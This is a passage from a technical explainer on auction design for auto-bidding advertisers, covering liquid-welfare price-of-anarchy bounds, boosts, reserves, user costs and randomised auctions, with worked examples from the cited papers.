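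The proof also indicates when the loss is smaller. The ratio can be close to 2 only if the items that go to the right bidders are almost free, because those bidders need nearly all their value to pay for items that should have gone to others. Competition for the rightly sold items raises their prices and leaves their winners less to spend on other items. If these winners pay a share s of what the rightly sold items are worth to them, P includes that payment as well, and the same reasoning limits the ratio to 2 − s. When s is one half, the auctions lose at most a third of the best possible welfare.

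The argument holds even if the bidders have not found their best bids. It also holds if some of them are profit maximisers, who bid their value in a second-price auction and never pay more than their value in total. Balseiro, Deng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* that the limit of 2 holds for any mixture of value maximisers, profit maximisers and bidders in between.

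A guarantee of half the value is weak for a large market, even as a worst-case limit. Anagnostides and colleagues call it "hardly reassuring" given that worldwide advertising spending passed $1 trillion in 2024.

### Adding budgets

A bidder short of budget may bid below its value, so Deng and colleagues treat bidders who have spent their whole budget as a separate case. Such a bidder already contributes its full budget to liquid welfare, which is the most it could contribute under any allocation, because its target guarantees that it won value at least equal to what it paid. The remaining bidders have money left and no reason to bid below value, so the argument about the two groups of items still works for everything that the best allocation gives them, and the limit stays at 2.

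Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta had proved a more general version for single-slot auctions. In their version, a bidder may have any number of limits, each capping its payment at a fixed amount plus an amount for every item it wins. A budget has only the fixed amount, and a target has only the per-item amounts. The bidder's contribution to liquid welfare is the lowest of these caps.

This makes the proof harder, because the limit that sets a bidder's lowest cap in equilibrium may differ from the one that sets it in the best allocation. An item that goes to the same bidder in both can then count for different amounts. The proof therefore uses an average of the bidder's caps, weighted by the shadow prices. In equilibrium, the bidder has exactly reached every limit with a positive shadow price, so those caps are equal and their average is the bidder's contribution. In the best allocation, the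 bidder's contribution is its lowest cap, which cannot exceed the average. The bidding formula also guarantees that the bidder's bid for an item is at least the average amount by which the item would raise the caps, so the proof can use that average in place of the item's value.

### VCG auctions with several slots

Deng and colleagues extended the limit of 2 to VCG auctions with any number of slots. Their proof divides a page's clicks into layers. If the top slot gets 200 clicks and the lower slot gets 100, the first layer is the 100 extra clicks that only the top advertiser gets, and the second is the 100 clicks that both advertisers get.

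VCG prices each layer separately, at the highest bid that doesn't win a place in it. In the earlier example with bids of $10, $4 and $2, the top advertiser pays $600, made up of $4 for each click in the first layer and $2 for each click in the second.

Each layer has a fixed number of places, so for every advertiser who wrongly has one, another who should have it is excluded. The excluded advertiser has bid at least its value, and the layer's price is at least that bid, so the advertiser who took the place pays at least what the clicks are worth to the excluded one. Adding up the layers gives the same two groups as before: clicks that go to the right advertisers, and clicks whose price is at least the value lost.

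In the shoe shop example, the shop bids $9 on the sock page for clicks worth $3 to it, and the sock seller bids $8. VCG would charge the shop $800 for the 100 extra clicks in the top slot, which is what those clicks are worth to the sock seller. They are worth only $300 to the shop, which covers the other $500 with its savings on the shoe page.

A second-price auction is a VCG auction with one slot, so the two-item example also applies to VCG, whose price of anarchy is exactly 2.

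### If bids fall below value

The proof fails if the bidder who should win an item bids less than its value. Suppose bidder 2 in the two-item example values item 2 at $10 but still bids $1. Bidder 1 values the item at $0.10 as before and now uses a multiplier of 101, so it bids $10.10. It wins both items, pays $1 and meets its target. Bidder 2 would have to pay $10.10 for something worth $10, so it can't gain by bidding more. Welfare is $1.10 out of a possible $11, a loss of 90%. If bidder 2's value rises further while it still bids $1, the loss approaches 100%.

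More generally, suppose every bid is at least a fraction g of value. The winner of a misallocated item then pays at least g times the item's best possible value, and the limit of 2 becomes 1 + 1/g. The limit is 3 if bidders may bid as little as half their value and 11 if they may bid as little as a tenth. It grows without bound as g approaches zero. Deng and colleagues state the same result as the share of welfare that the auction guarantees, g/(1 + g).

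A single-item second-price auction among profit maximisers can have very inefficient equilibria, in which one bidder bids low and another overbids. Most research excludes these equilibria by assuming that nobody overbids. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) calls this assumption standard and describes it as a strong form of risk aversion. *Liquid Price of Anarchy* (2015) makes the same assumption for bidders with budgets and also requires each bidder's bids to total no more than its budget.

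Researchers can't assume that value maximisers with targets never overbid, because overbidding is their best plan. They assume instead that these bidders never underbid. In *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*, which studies profit maximisers, Feldman and Shabtai (2020) argue that theorists had completely overlooked the no-underbidding assumption, although empirical studies of second-price auctions show bidders avoiding low bids. They find a price of anarchy of exactly 1.5 when bidders neither overbid nor underbid and extra items add less value the more a bidder already has.

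In second-price and VCG auctions, a bidder with enough budget has good reason not to bid below value. Suppose a bidder bids $6 for an item worth $10. Raising the bid to $10 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $6 and $10. The bidder then wins the item for no more than it is worth, which adds value without making the bidder's target harder to meet. The higher bid is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so the lower bid is dominated. Balseiro and colleagues prove that undominated bids in VCG auctions are at least as high as value for every bidder who should win a slot, and the proof of the limit of 2 requires only this result.

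An equilibrium can include low bids even if every bidder bids uniformly. Bidder 2's bid of $1 for a $10 item is uniform and part of an equilibrium, because no higher bid would help while bidder 1 bids $10.10. The 2024 survey states the limit of 2 for all equilibria in uniform bids, but its definition of those equilibria allows any multiplier from zero upwards, so the statement is false if taken literally. The 2019 proof avoids this problem by assuming that bidders follow the bidding formula, which never gives a multiplier below 1 to a bidder with only a target.

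The survey describes the assumptions of uniform and undominated bidding as mild in practice. That seems fair for second-price and VCG auctions, where bidding up to value is safe whatever the rivals do. This doesn't hold in auctions where a higher bid can raise the bidder's own price. The assumptions also don't improve the worst case, since in the original two-item example both bidders bid uniformly, neither uses a dominated bid, and the bids are an equilibrium.

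### Why the bidders must differ

Overbidding does no harm if everyone does it to the same degree. If all bidders multiply their values by 3, the one with the highest value still makes the highest bid. An item can go to the wrong bidder only when bidders' multipliers differ by a larger factor than their values do. In the two-item example, bidder 2's value for item 2 is 10 times bidder 1's, but bidder 1's multiplier is 11 times bidder 2's, so bidder 1 wins the item.

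Suppose two bidders draw their values for each item independently and evenly between $0 and $1. On average, the higher value is 67 cents and the lower is 33 cents. If both bidders use a multiplier of 2, the one with the higher value wins each item and pays twice the lower value, or 67 cents on average. This equals the average value of the items won, so both bidders just meet their targets. Neither can buy more without missing its target, because every further item would cost more than twice its value to that bidder. The allocation is efficient even though both bid twice their value. With 10 such bidders, the multiplier would be only 1.11, because the two highest values for each item would be closer together on average.

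Deng and colleagues note that when all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, any symmetric equilibrium, in which they all use the same bidding strategy, is efficient. Balseiro and colleagues add that such an equilibrium also maximizes the platform's revenue. The allocation can be inefficient only if advertisers differ, so both groups based their simulations on real auction data, which capture those differences.

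The range of the multipliers also limits the loss. If all of them are between 1 and 1.25, a winner's value is at least 80% of the highest value for that item, so the auctions lose at most 20% of the total value. A large loss requires some bidders to have far more slack than others. This could easily happen in advertising, where one advertiser may have many searches that hardly anyone else wants, such as searches for its own brand, while another has to compete for every click.

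## Correcting the ranking with estimates of value (from 2021)

In the two-item example, bidder 1 takes an item that is worth ten times as much to bidder 2. A platform can't detect this mistake from the bids alone, because a bidder who values the item at $1.10 could also bid $1.10. But if the platform predicts sales and knows the advertisers' targets, it can estimate their scaled values. Since 2021, researchers have proposed auctions that use such estimates to make it harder for a bidder to win an item that is worth more to someone else.

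### Boosts

A boost is an amount that the auctioneer adds to a bid when ranking bidders and deducts from the price if that bidder wins. Deng and colleagues give each bidder i its own boost zᵢ in each auction. For a single slot, the rules are:

- The bidder with the highest score, bᵢ + zᵢ, wins.
- The winner pays the second-highest score minus its own boost, or nothing if the result is negative.

The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Because this price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid, the auction remains truthful, and a value maximiser still does best with a single bid multiplier. In the simplest version, uniform boosts, each bidder's boost is its value times c, the boost weight.

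If c is 0.5 in the two-item example, bidder 1 gets a boost of $0.05 for item 2 and bidder 2 gets a boost of $0.50. If bidder 2 bids $1, its score is $1.50, so bidder 1 would have to pay $1.45 to win. Bidder 1's total value for both items is only $1.10, so it would miss its target even though it gets item 1 for free. Item 2 therefore goes to bidder 2. Any boost weight above 1/9 would be enough.

To prove a general bound, take an item that is worth v* to the bidder who values it most but goes to a bidder who values it at v. The losing bidder has bid at least v* and has a boost of cv*, so the winner pays at least

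v* + cv* − cv = v* + c(v* − v).

Without boosts, the winner might pay only v*. Boosts add an amount proportional to the value lost, so worse mistakes are more expensive.

Now add up all the misallocated items. Let M* be their best possible value and M their value to the bidders who actually win them. The winners pay at least (1 + c)M* − cM in total. Every bidder meets its target, so total payment is at most the liquid welfare L, and

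M* ≤ (L + cM)/(1 + c).

The other items are already with the right bidders and contribute L − M. The best possible liquid welfare is therefore L − M + M*, which is at most

L × (c + 2)/(c + 1).

| Boost weight c | Price of anarchy | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 9 | 1.1 | 9% |

No better bound is possible for uniform boosts. Suppose item 1 is worth $1.50 to bidder 1 instead of $1. With c at 0.5, bidder 1 can afford $1.45 for item 2, so it can win both items. Liquid welfare is then $1.60 out of a possible $2.50. As bidder 1's value for item 2 shrinks to zero, the ratio of possible to actual liquid welfare approaches 1.67.

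Boosts do not have to be proportional to value. Deng and colleagues prove the same bound for VCG auctions with several slots if, for any two bidders, the difference between their boosts is at least c times the difference between their values. They suggest that boosts could also reflect the quality of an ad and the platform's own costs.

### Budgets and revenue

Uniform boosts can make the allocation worse when bidders have budgets, because the bidder with the highest value for an item may have no budget left to pay for it. In the earlier example, an advertiser with a $10 budget values three items at $12, $9 and $10, and its rivals bid their values of $4, $6 and $8. Liquid welfare is highest, at $24, if the advertiser gets only the first item, but a boost proportional to value would help it win all three.

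Deng and colleagues therefore propose benchmark boosts. The platform works out a good allocation, the benchmark, then boosts the bidders who win under it. With one slot, the benchmark winner gets a boost of c times its value and the other bidders get none. With several slots, each benchmark winner gets a boost of c times the sum of its own value and the values of the winners ranked below it.

| Boosts | Prices of the three items to the advertiser | Items it buys | Liquid welfare |
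|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4, $6, $8 | First and second | $18 |
| Uniform, c = 1 | $0, $3, $6 | All three | $10 |
| Benchmark, c = 1 | $0, $12, $16 | First | $24 |

With uniform boosts, the advertiser buys everything for $9, but only $10 of its $31 of value counts. With benchmark boosts, the second and third items cost more than its budget.

The price of anarchy for benchmark boosts is again (c + 2)/(c + 1), but it is measured against the benchmark's liquid welfare. If the best allocation has 1.2 times the benchmark's liquid welfare, the bound relative to that allocation is (c + 2)/(c + 1) multiplied by 1.2. The quality of the outcome therefore depends on how well the platform can solve the allocation problem in advance.

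Higher boost weights improve the bound, but they can reduce revenue because the winner's boost comes off its price. Suppose two bidders value an item at $10 and $8 and bid those amounts. With uniform boosts, the winner pays

$8 + 8c − 10c = $8 − 2c,

which falls to zero when c reaches 4. Value maximisers then have more slack and raise their bids, which brings back some of the revenue. But large boosts also make it much more expensive to win one more item, so many bidders can't find anything to spend their savings on. Revenue tends to zero as c grows, and Deng and colleagues advise caution in choosing the weight.

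### Reserve prices

A reserve price is the lowest price at which a bidder may win, and a personalised reserve differs between bidders. Boosts make it more expensive to take an item from the bidder who values it most, while reserves reduce the savings that other bidders could use to take it.

In the two-item example, suppose the platform sets each bidder's reserve at half its value. Bidder 1 now pays $0.50 for item 1 instead of getting it for free. Item 2 would still cost it $1, so winning both would mean paying $1.50 for $1.10 of value. Bidder 1 can't afford that, so item 2 goes to bidder 2. Any reserve above $0.10 on item 1 would have the same effect.

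If all bidders were profit maximisers, reserves below value wouldn't change who wins a truthful auction. Bidders would bid their values, so they would clear the reserves and keep the same ranking. The reserves would only move money from the bidders to the platform. But a value maximiser has to lower its multiplier to keep meeting its target when reserves raise its payments, which brings its bids closer to its values.

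### Estimates that are partly wrong

Platforms can only estimate value, and Balseiro and colleagues calculate how much the errors matter. They assume that every estimate lies between a fraction g of the bidder's value and the value itself. If g is 0.5, for example, the platform may estimate a value of $10 at anything from $5 to $10.

The limit of 2 on the price of anarchy falls to 2 − s when bidders pay at least a share s of value for the items that rightly go to them. If each reserve equals the estimate, that share is at least g, so the limit is 2 − g.

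With boosts alone, the bound is also 2 − g if the platform sets each boost at 1/(1 − g) times its estimate, which is twice the estimate when g = 0.5. The more accurate the estimates, the larger the boosts can be. When the platform uses each estimate as both a reserve and a boost, the bound improves to 2/(1 + g).

| | Price of anarchy | Value at g = 0.5 | Value at g = 0.9 | Guaranteed revenue, as a share of best liquid welfare |
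|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 2 − g | 1.5 | 1.1 | g |
| Boosts | 2 − g | 1.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Both | 2/(1 + g) | 1.33 | 1.05 | g |

These bounds hold for VCG auctions with any mixture of value maximisers and profit maximisers, and the platform doesn't need to know which bidders are which.

Balseiro and colleagues also show that none of the three bounds can be improved. For g = 0.5, their worst cases are variants of the two-item example. Bidder 2 again values only item 2, at $1, and bidder 1 values the items as follows, plus a tiny amount that decides the outcome.

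| | Bidder 1's value for item 1 | Bidder 1's value for item 2 | Bidder 1's payment for both | Best liquid welfare | Liquid welfare achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | $2 | almost $0 | $2 | $3 | $2 |
| Boosts | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 | $1.50 | $1 |
| Both | $1 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2 | $1.50 |

Each case requires an estimate to be wrong in the most damaging way. In the first, the platform sets a reserve of only $1 on item 1, which leaves bidder 1 just enough savings to buy item 2. In the second, it estimates both bidders' values for item 2 at $0.50, which is right for bidder 1 but half of bidder 2's true value, so their boosts are equal and cancel out. The third case combines both errors.

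Reserves are more sensitive than boosts to overestimates of value. If the platform sets a reserve of $1.20 on item 1 in the original two-item example, bidder 1 can't afford it and the item goes unsold. Liquid welfare falls to $1, from $1.10 without a reserve. Too high a boost for item 1 does no harm, because nobody else wants that item. If the platform overestimates every value by the same percentage, all the boosts grow by that percentage, which has the same effect as raising the boost weight.

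The platform can avoid reserves above value by scaling its estimates down, but it needs to know how large the errors can be, which Balseiro and colleagues name as a limitation of their results. One way to bound the errors is to use a prediction model that reports a range for each value. If the model puts a value between $0.80 and $1.25, the platform can set the reserve at $0.80, which is at least 64% of the true value if the range is correct. If all ranges are correct and this narrow, g is 0.64 and the bound for reserves is 1.36.

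### Guarantees for a single advertiser

A bound on total welfare does not limit how much an individual advertiser can lose. Suppose bidder 1 values item 1 at $10 and has no use for item 2, while bidder 2 values the items at $5 and $10. Bidder 1 bids its value. Bidder 2 can triple its bids, win both items for $10 and get $15 of value. Bidder 1 then gets nothing, although total welfare falls by only a quarter, from $20 to $15.

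The example comes from *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2022), which studies how far reserves protect an advertiser in this position. With reserves above half of value, bidder 2 would have to pay more than $5 for item 2 and $10 for item 1, so its total payment would exceed its total value of $15.

Their general result is for VCG auctions with reserves of accuracy g. Let m be the advertiser's bid multiplier, V the value it would get in the efficient allocation, and W the value that all its rivals together would get there. The advertiser is certain to keep at least the share

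1 − (1 − g)/(m − 1) × W/V

of V, as long as m is above 1 and every bidder meets its target. Rivals may bid in any way they like. Better estimates help because they leave rivals less to spend on overbidding, and a higher multiplier helps because it raises the price of outbidding the advertiser. But the advertiser can't choose any multiplier it likes, since a very high one could make it miss its own target.

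An advertiser with half of the market's value and a multiplier of 2 is guaranteed a share of g. An advertiser with a tenth of the market's value and the same multiplier is guaranteed 55% when g = 0.95, but nothing when g = 0.8, because the formula gives a negative number. This is a serious weakness, because small advertisers are most at risk from rivals with large savings. Deng and colleagues derive a better version that counts only the rivals who could take the advertiser's items, but it is hard to compute when there are many auctions.

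The formula can't be improved in general, because for any g and m there are markets in which the advertiser gets exactly this share. With equally good estimates, no other truthful auction that allocates slots by the bids without regard to who made them can do strictly better, even if it is randomized.

### Ads that annoy their viewers

Liquid welfare leaves out an ad's effect on the people who see it. An intrusive ad can take up their time and attention, and may lead them to ignore later ads. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) subtracts this user cost from the advertiser's value and assumes that the platform can measure it.

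VCG extends easily to this case. The platform ranks ads by bid minus user cost, shows no ad if every result is negative, and charges the winner the lowest bid that would have won. The outcome is efficient with profit maximisers, but the efficiency loss has no upper limit with value maximisers, because a bidder's multiplier inflates its bid but not the user cost.

This can happen with a single advertiser and two ad views:

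| | Value to the advertiser | User cost | Value minus user cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | $0.10 | $0.90 | −$0.80 |
| View 2 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

The platform should sell only view 2, for a net gain of $1. The advertiser has no rivals, so it pays the user cost for each view. If it bids at least 9 times its values, it wins both views for $10.90, which is less than their total value of $11.10. The net gain is then only $0.20. If view 1 were worth $0.01 and had a user cost of $0.99, the net gain from selling both would be $0.02.

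Raising all user costs by the same factor can solve the problem for one advertiser but keep another from buying anything. If the platform multiplies user costs by 1.05, the two views cost $11.45 together, so the first advertiser can afford only view 2. Suppose a second advertiser has a view like view 1 and another worth $101 at a user cost of $100. At a factor of 1.05, the better view would cost $105, so the second advertiser would buy nothing. A factor of 1.01 or less would let it buy, but would also let the first advertiser buy both of its views again. Deng and colleagues extend this pattern to many advertisers and prove that no single factor gives any guarantee.

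Their solution is to choose a separate factor for each auction. The factor sets the minimum price for the ad with the highest net value halfway between its user cost and its value. For view 2, that price is $10.50. If no ad is worth more than its user cost, as with view 1, the platform shows none. These minimum prices work much like reserves, except that the scaled user costs also affect the ranking. In every auction, the payment exceeds the user cost by at least half of the best possible net gain. Total value is at least total payment, so the auctions achieve at least half of the best possible total net gain, which gives a price of anarchy of 2.

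If the factor must be the same in all auctions but may differ between bidders, a similar design gives a bound of 4. Both designs require information about the bidders' values, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform may not have it.

### When estimates contain news about each other

So far, we have assumed that each bidder knows its own values. In practice, auto-bidders have to predict them, and the highest of several predictions is likely to be too high, so the winner tends to have overestimated its value. This is known as the winner's curse. Other bidders' predictions could help correct the error, for instance if their models account for a feature of the viewer that the winner's model does not.

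Banchio, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Autobidding with Interdependent Values*, assume that each bidder's prediction is right on average but that rivals' predictions may contain further information about its value. They show that uniform bidding is then no longer optimal in a second-price auction, because the winner can learn about the item's value from the second-highest bid, which also sets the price. The efficiency loss has no upper limit in both second-price and first-price auctions.

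For example, suppose that only one of 100 ad views comes from a real shopper and the other 99 are worthless. The shopper's view is worth $100 to advertiser 1 and $2 to advertiser 2. Advertiser 1's model can't distinguish this view from the others, so it estimates that each is worth $1. Advertiser 2's model can identify the shopper's view.

Advertiser 1 bids $1 for every view, and advertiser 2 uses a multiplier of 51, so it bids $102 for the shopper and wins at a price of $1. To outbid it, advertiser 1 would have to bid more than $102 on every view and would pay $102 for the shopper, which is more than the 100 views are worth to it. Neither advertiser can do better, and the auctions produce $2 of value instead of $100, even though advertiser 1 bids exactly what it believes each view is worth.

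Banchio and colleagues propose a Contextual Second Price Auction. The platform combines all the predictions into a better estimate of each bidder's value, adjusts each bid accordingly, and runs a second-price auction with the adjusted bids. In the example, the platform would multiply advertiser 1's bid by 100 for the shopper and by zero for the other views. Advertiser 2 would then have to pay $100 for a view worth $2 to it, and it has no savings to cover the difference.

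The idea comes from open auctions, in which bidders learn by watching each other's bids. An open auction takes several rounds, which is impractical while a web page loads, but the contextual auction takes only one. It makes uniform bidding optimal again and returns the price of anarchy to 2.

The contextual auction always achieves at least half the welfare of an ordinary second-price auction. In some cases it achieves vastly more, but in others it achieves only about half. Better information removes one source of error but not the original one, which is that bidders with savings can overbid.

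### What the platform must know

An auction is still useful when the platform has estimates of the values, because the bids correct some of the errors in the estimates and the estimates correct some of the distortion in the bids. Suppose the platform ignored bids and gave each item to the bidder with the highest estimate. If estimates can be as low as a fraction g of value, the winner might value the item at only g times the highest value, for a ratio of 1/g. At g = 0.5 this is 2, no better than a plain VCG auction. With the same estimates, a VCG auction guarantees 1.5 with reserves and 1.33 with reserves and boosts.

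Whether the platform has usable estimates depends on who runs the auto-bidder. If the platform runs it, it already calculates a value for each ad view to bid. Banchio and colleagues call it a standard assumption that the platform knows each bidder's prediction. If a third party runs the auto-bidder, the platform can still predict sales for the third party's clients, but it may not know their targets, and without a target it can't turn a predicted sale into a scaled value.

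Advertisers may also have reason to mislead the platform. In the two-item example with reserves at half of value, bidder 1 pays $0.50 for item 1. If it enters a target half as high, its estimated value falls to $0.50 and its reserve to $0.25. The auction is truthful in that a profit maximiser can't gain by changing its bid while its reserve stays fixed, but this doesn't cover how the platform sets the reserve. Balseiro and colleagues acknowledge that learning the estimates can affect advertisers' incentives, but they don't analyse this problem.

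The guarantees assume that the platform applies its estimates honestly, and none of these designs gives advertisers a way to check. Accurate reserves let the platform collect at least a fraction g of the best possible liquid welfare, so it has a financial motive to set them high, whatever the effect on efficiency. An advertiser that sees only its final price can't tell whether a rival's bid or its own reserve set that price. Boosts give the platform less reason to exaggerate its estimates, because they are subtracted from the winner's price, but they also let it favour one advertiser over another.

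## Randomised auctions that see only the bids (2022)

When a third party runs the auto-bidder, the platform may see only the bids, so it can't base boosts or reserves on values. In *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting*, Aranyak Mehta proves that an auction with two bidders can still improve on the second-price auction's price of anarchy of 2 by choosing the winner partly at random when the bids are close.

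### Charging more for a large lead

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the same whether it outbids its closest rival by a little or a lot. Charging more for a large lead would make overbidding more expensive. But in a truthful auction, a higher bid can raise a bidder's payment only if it also raises its chance of winning, so a bidder with a narrow lead must sometimes lose.

Mehta's auction, called RAND, has two settings, A and p, where A is at least 1 and p is at most one half:

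- If the higher bid is at least A times the lower bid, the higher bidder wins.
- Otherwise, the higher bidder wins with probability 1 − p and the lower bidder with probability p.

(The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues swaps the two probabilities in its description.)

To find the truthful prices, suppose the rival bids r. As a bidder raises its bid from zero, its chance of winning goes up in three steps: by p at a bid of r/A, by 1 − 2p at r, and by another p at A × r. The truthful price charges for each step at the bid where it occurs. A certain win therefore costs

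r × (p/A + 1 − 2p + pA).

The best guarantee Mehta found uses p = 0.4 and A = 1.703. If the rival bids $10, these settings give the following prices:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Below $5.87 | 0 | $0 |
| $5.87 to $10 | 40% | $2.35 |
| $10 to $17.03 | 60% | $4.35 |
| $17.03 or more | 100% | $11.16 |

A profit maximiser wants every step that costs less per unit of winning probability than the item is worth to it. Bidding its value gets it exactly those steps, so RAND is truthful, and a value maximiser still does best by bidding a single multiple of its values. Winning with certainty costs 11.6% more than in a second-price auction. If A is 1, the extra charge disappears and RAND is a second-price auction.

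RAND's disadvantage appears when bids are close. Suppose two bidders value an item at $10 and $9. A second-price auction would give it to the first bidder. Under RAND, if the second bids at least $9, the first would have to pay at least $10.04 to be certain of winning, so it can't afford more than a 60% chance. RAND also collects less money in close contests. Bids of $10 and $9 yield an expected $6.26 in total, compared with $9 in a second-price auction, and the bidders can use the difference to overbid elsewhere.

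RAND's guarantee holds for any values, although Mehta notes that one would expect the gains to exceed the losses only if the platform tuned A and p to the bidders' values. *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (Fu, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier randomised auction that relies on assumptions about how values are distributed. Like RAND, it treats large leads differently from small ones, but it is designed to raise more revenue from profit maximisers, and it sometimes leaves the item unsold, whereas RAND always sells it.

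### The two-item example under RAND

Bidder 1 values item 1 at $1 and item 2 at $0.10, and bidder 2 values them at $0 and $1. Suppose bidder 2 bids its values. Winning item 2 with certainty would then cost bidder 1 $1.116, more than the $1.10 that both items together are worth to it. Bidder 1 therefore has to accept a 60% chance of winning item 2, at an expected payment of $0.435.

Bidder 1's old multiplier of 11 no longer gives an equilibrium. If bidder 1 bids $1.10 for item 2, bidder 2 can bid more and get the 60% chance for an expected payment of $0.48, less than the $0.60 the chance is worth to it. Bidder 1 has to bid more than about $1.38 to prevent this. Suppose it uses a multiplier of 15 and bids $1.50.

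| | Chance of winning item 2 | Expected total value | Expected total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 now | 60% | $1.06 | $0.43 |
| Bidder 1 with a higher bid | 100% | $1.10 | $1.12 |
| Bidder 2 now | 40% | $0.40 | $0.35 |
| Bidder 2 with a higher bid | 60% | $0.60 | $0.65 |
| Bidder 2 with a much higher bid | 100% | $1.00 | $1.67 |

Both bidders meet their targets, and neither can raise its chance of winning without missing its target, so the bids are an equilibrium. Liquid welfare is $1.46 ($1 from item 1 and $0.46 from item 2), compared with $1.10 in the second-price auction. No equilibrium of this example has lower liquid welfare under RAND unless bidder 2 bids below its value, because bidder 1 can never afford to win with certainty.

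A small change in the values removes this protection. If item 2 is worth $0.90 to bidder 2, bidder 1 can win it with certainty for only $1.004. Bidder 1 can then bid $1.60 and take both items, which leaves liquid welfare at $1.10 out of a possible $1.90.

### Why the price of anarchy is 1.896

The right bidder for an item is the one who values it most, and it bids at least its value. As in the proof of the limit of 2, Mehta uses the fact that liquid welfare L is at least the value that goes to the right bidders and at least the total payment. For RAND, the proof divides the items into four groups by how the right bidder's bid compares with the other bid.

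| Right bidder's bid, relative to the other bid | Chance that the right bidder wins | Smallest payment, as a share of the item's best value | Chance + 0.896 × payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower by a factor of 1.703 or more | 0 | 1.116 | 1.00 |
| Lower by a smaller factor | 0.4 | 0.670 | 1.00 |
| Higher by a factor of less than 1.703 | 0.6 | 0.490 | 1.04 |
| Higher by a factor of 1.703 or more | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

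Multiply the second column by each item's best value and add up all the items. The sum can't exceed L, and neither can the corresponding sum for the third column. So the sum for the last column is at most L + 0.896L. Every entry in that column is at least 1, which gives

best possible liquid welfare ≤ 1.896L.

The weight of 0.896 is 1/1.116, chosen so that the first row equals 1. Increasing A would raise the price of winning with certainty and allow a smaller weight, but the second row would then fall below 1. Mehta found p = 0.4 by a search. The more natural choice of p = 1/3, which makes the three steps equal, gives a ratio of about 1.91.

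For these settings the bound is exact. In the two-item example, let item 2 be worth $0.896 to bidder 2 and almost nothing to bidder 1. A certain win then costs $1, which bidder 1 can just afford, and liquid welfare is about $1 out of a possible $1.896. RAND improves only slightly on 2, lowering the largest possible loss from 50% to about 47%. The proof covers auctions with one slot and bidders who have targets but no budget limits.

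### Auctions without randomness

RAND is both randomised and truthful, which raises the question of whether a platform could do as well by changing only the prices. Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, prove that it can't. Every deterministic auction has a price of anarchy of at least 2, even with two bidders, under these assumptions:

- The highest bidder wins.
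- The winner's price never falls when either bid rises.
- The price has no upper limit as both bids rise together.

Without the last assumption, an equilibrium might not exist. If the price could never exceed $5, for example, two bidders who each valued the item at more than $5 could keep outbidding each other forever.

The proof chooses the bids first and then finds values that make those bids an equilibrium. For example, in an auction where the winner pays the average of the two bids, bidder 1 might bid $100 for item 2, so bidder 2 would have to pay more than $100 to win it. If the item is worth $99 to bidder 2 and one cent to bidder 1, bidder 2 bids its value and loses, and bidder 1 pays $99.50. Bidder 1 also bids $1 for item 1, which nobody else wants, and pays $0.50. If item 1 is worth $100.50 to bidder 1, it can afford both. Liquid welfare is then $100.51, and the maximum possible is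 $199.50, or 1.98 times as much. Larger bids bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 2, and the same construction works for any pricing rule that meets the assumptions.

Bidder 1 uses a very different multiplier for each item here, as it can when an auction is not truthful. The proof doesn't apply if bidders have to use the same multiplier for every item.

The published version, *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding*, contains a stronger result. For any equilibrium of a second-price auction with uniform bidding, every other deterministic auction has an equilibrium with the same outcome. A platform therefore can't remove the second-price auction's bad equilibria by changing the pricing rule, and it may add new ones.

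### When winners pay their own bids

Giving up truthfulness does help in combination with randomness. Liaw and colleagues propose a randomised first-price auction for two bidders. As in RAND, the higher bidder wins for certain if its bid is at least A times the other. If its lead is smaller, it wins with probability

½ × (1 + ln(higher bid / lower bid) / ln A).

With A set to 1.4, the higher bidder's chance of winning rises from 50% at a tie to 77% with a lead of 20% and 100% with a lead of 40%. The winner pays its own bid.

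To win with certainty, a bidder must now pay at least 1.4 times the rival's value. If it bid less, the rival could win some of the time by bidding its own value. The rival would then pay exactly what the item is worth to it, so it would gain value without using any of its slack. In RAND, the corresponding figure was only 1.116.

The disadvantage is that bidders who share an item may shade their bids. A slightly higher bid brings a better chance of winning, but it also raises the price the bidder pays every time it wins. A bidder with value v and bid b, facing a rival bid of r, can gain by raising b as long as

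b < v / (1 + ln A + ln(b/r)).

When the bids are tied, a bidder therefore bids at least 75% of its value. Combining value and payments as in the proof for RAND then gives a price of anarchy of at most 1.8. The proof covers non-uniform bidding and doesn't require equilibrium, only that each bidder meets its target and can't gain by changing its bid for a single item. Liaw and colleagues do not give an example that reaches 1.8, so the true worst case could be lower.

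Most of the improvement comes from the prices. If the auction kept the same chances of winning but used truthful prices, a guaranteed win would cost only 1.02 times the rival's bid, and the price of anarchy would be at least 1.98. Choosing a better A for the truthful version lowers its price of anarchy to about 1.9, roughly the same as RAND's.

The randomised first-price auction has a better guarantee than RAND, but it doesn't do better in every market. In the two-item example, bidder 2 has no savings and bids $1 for item 2. Bidder 1 bids almost nothing for item 1 and about $1.27 for item 2, which it wins 85% of the time. Liquid welfare is about $1.23, compared with $1.46 under RAND. If bidder 2 instead values item 2 at $0.90, liquid welfare is about $1.17, compared with $1.10 under RAND.

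Bidding is also harder because a single multiplier is no longer optimal. In the example, bidder 1's multiplier is close to zero for one item and almost 13 for the other. Liaw and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem to find each bidder's best bids in their simulations, although they report that this can be done fairly efficiently.

The simulations are small and use made-up values. In two of them, two advertisers compete for 50 ad views with randomly drawn values, and the randomised first-price auction with a well-chosen A beats both the second-price auction and the truthful randomised one. Randomness helps most in a version of the two-item example. It does slight harm in the last case, a single ad view that the advertisers value at 1 and 0.9. The experiments illustrate the theory but give little evidence of how often real markets resemble the cases where randomness helps.

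### Many bidders

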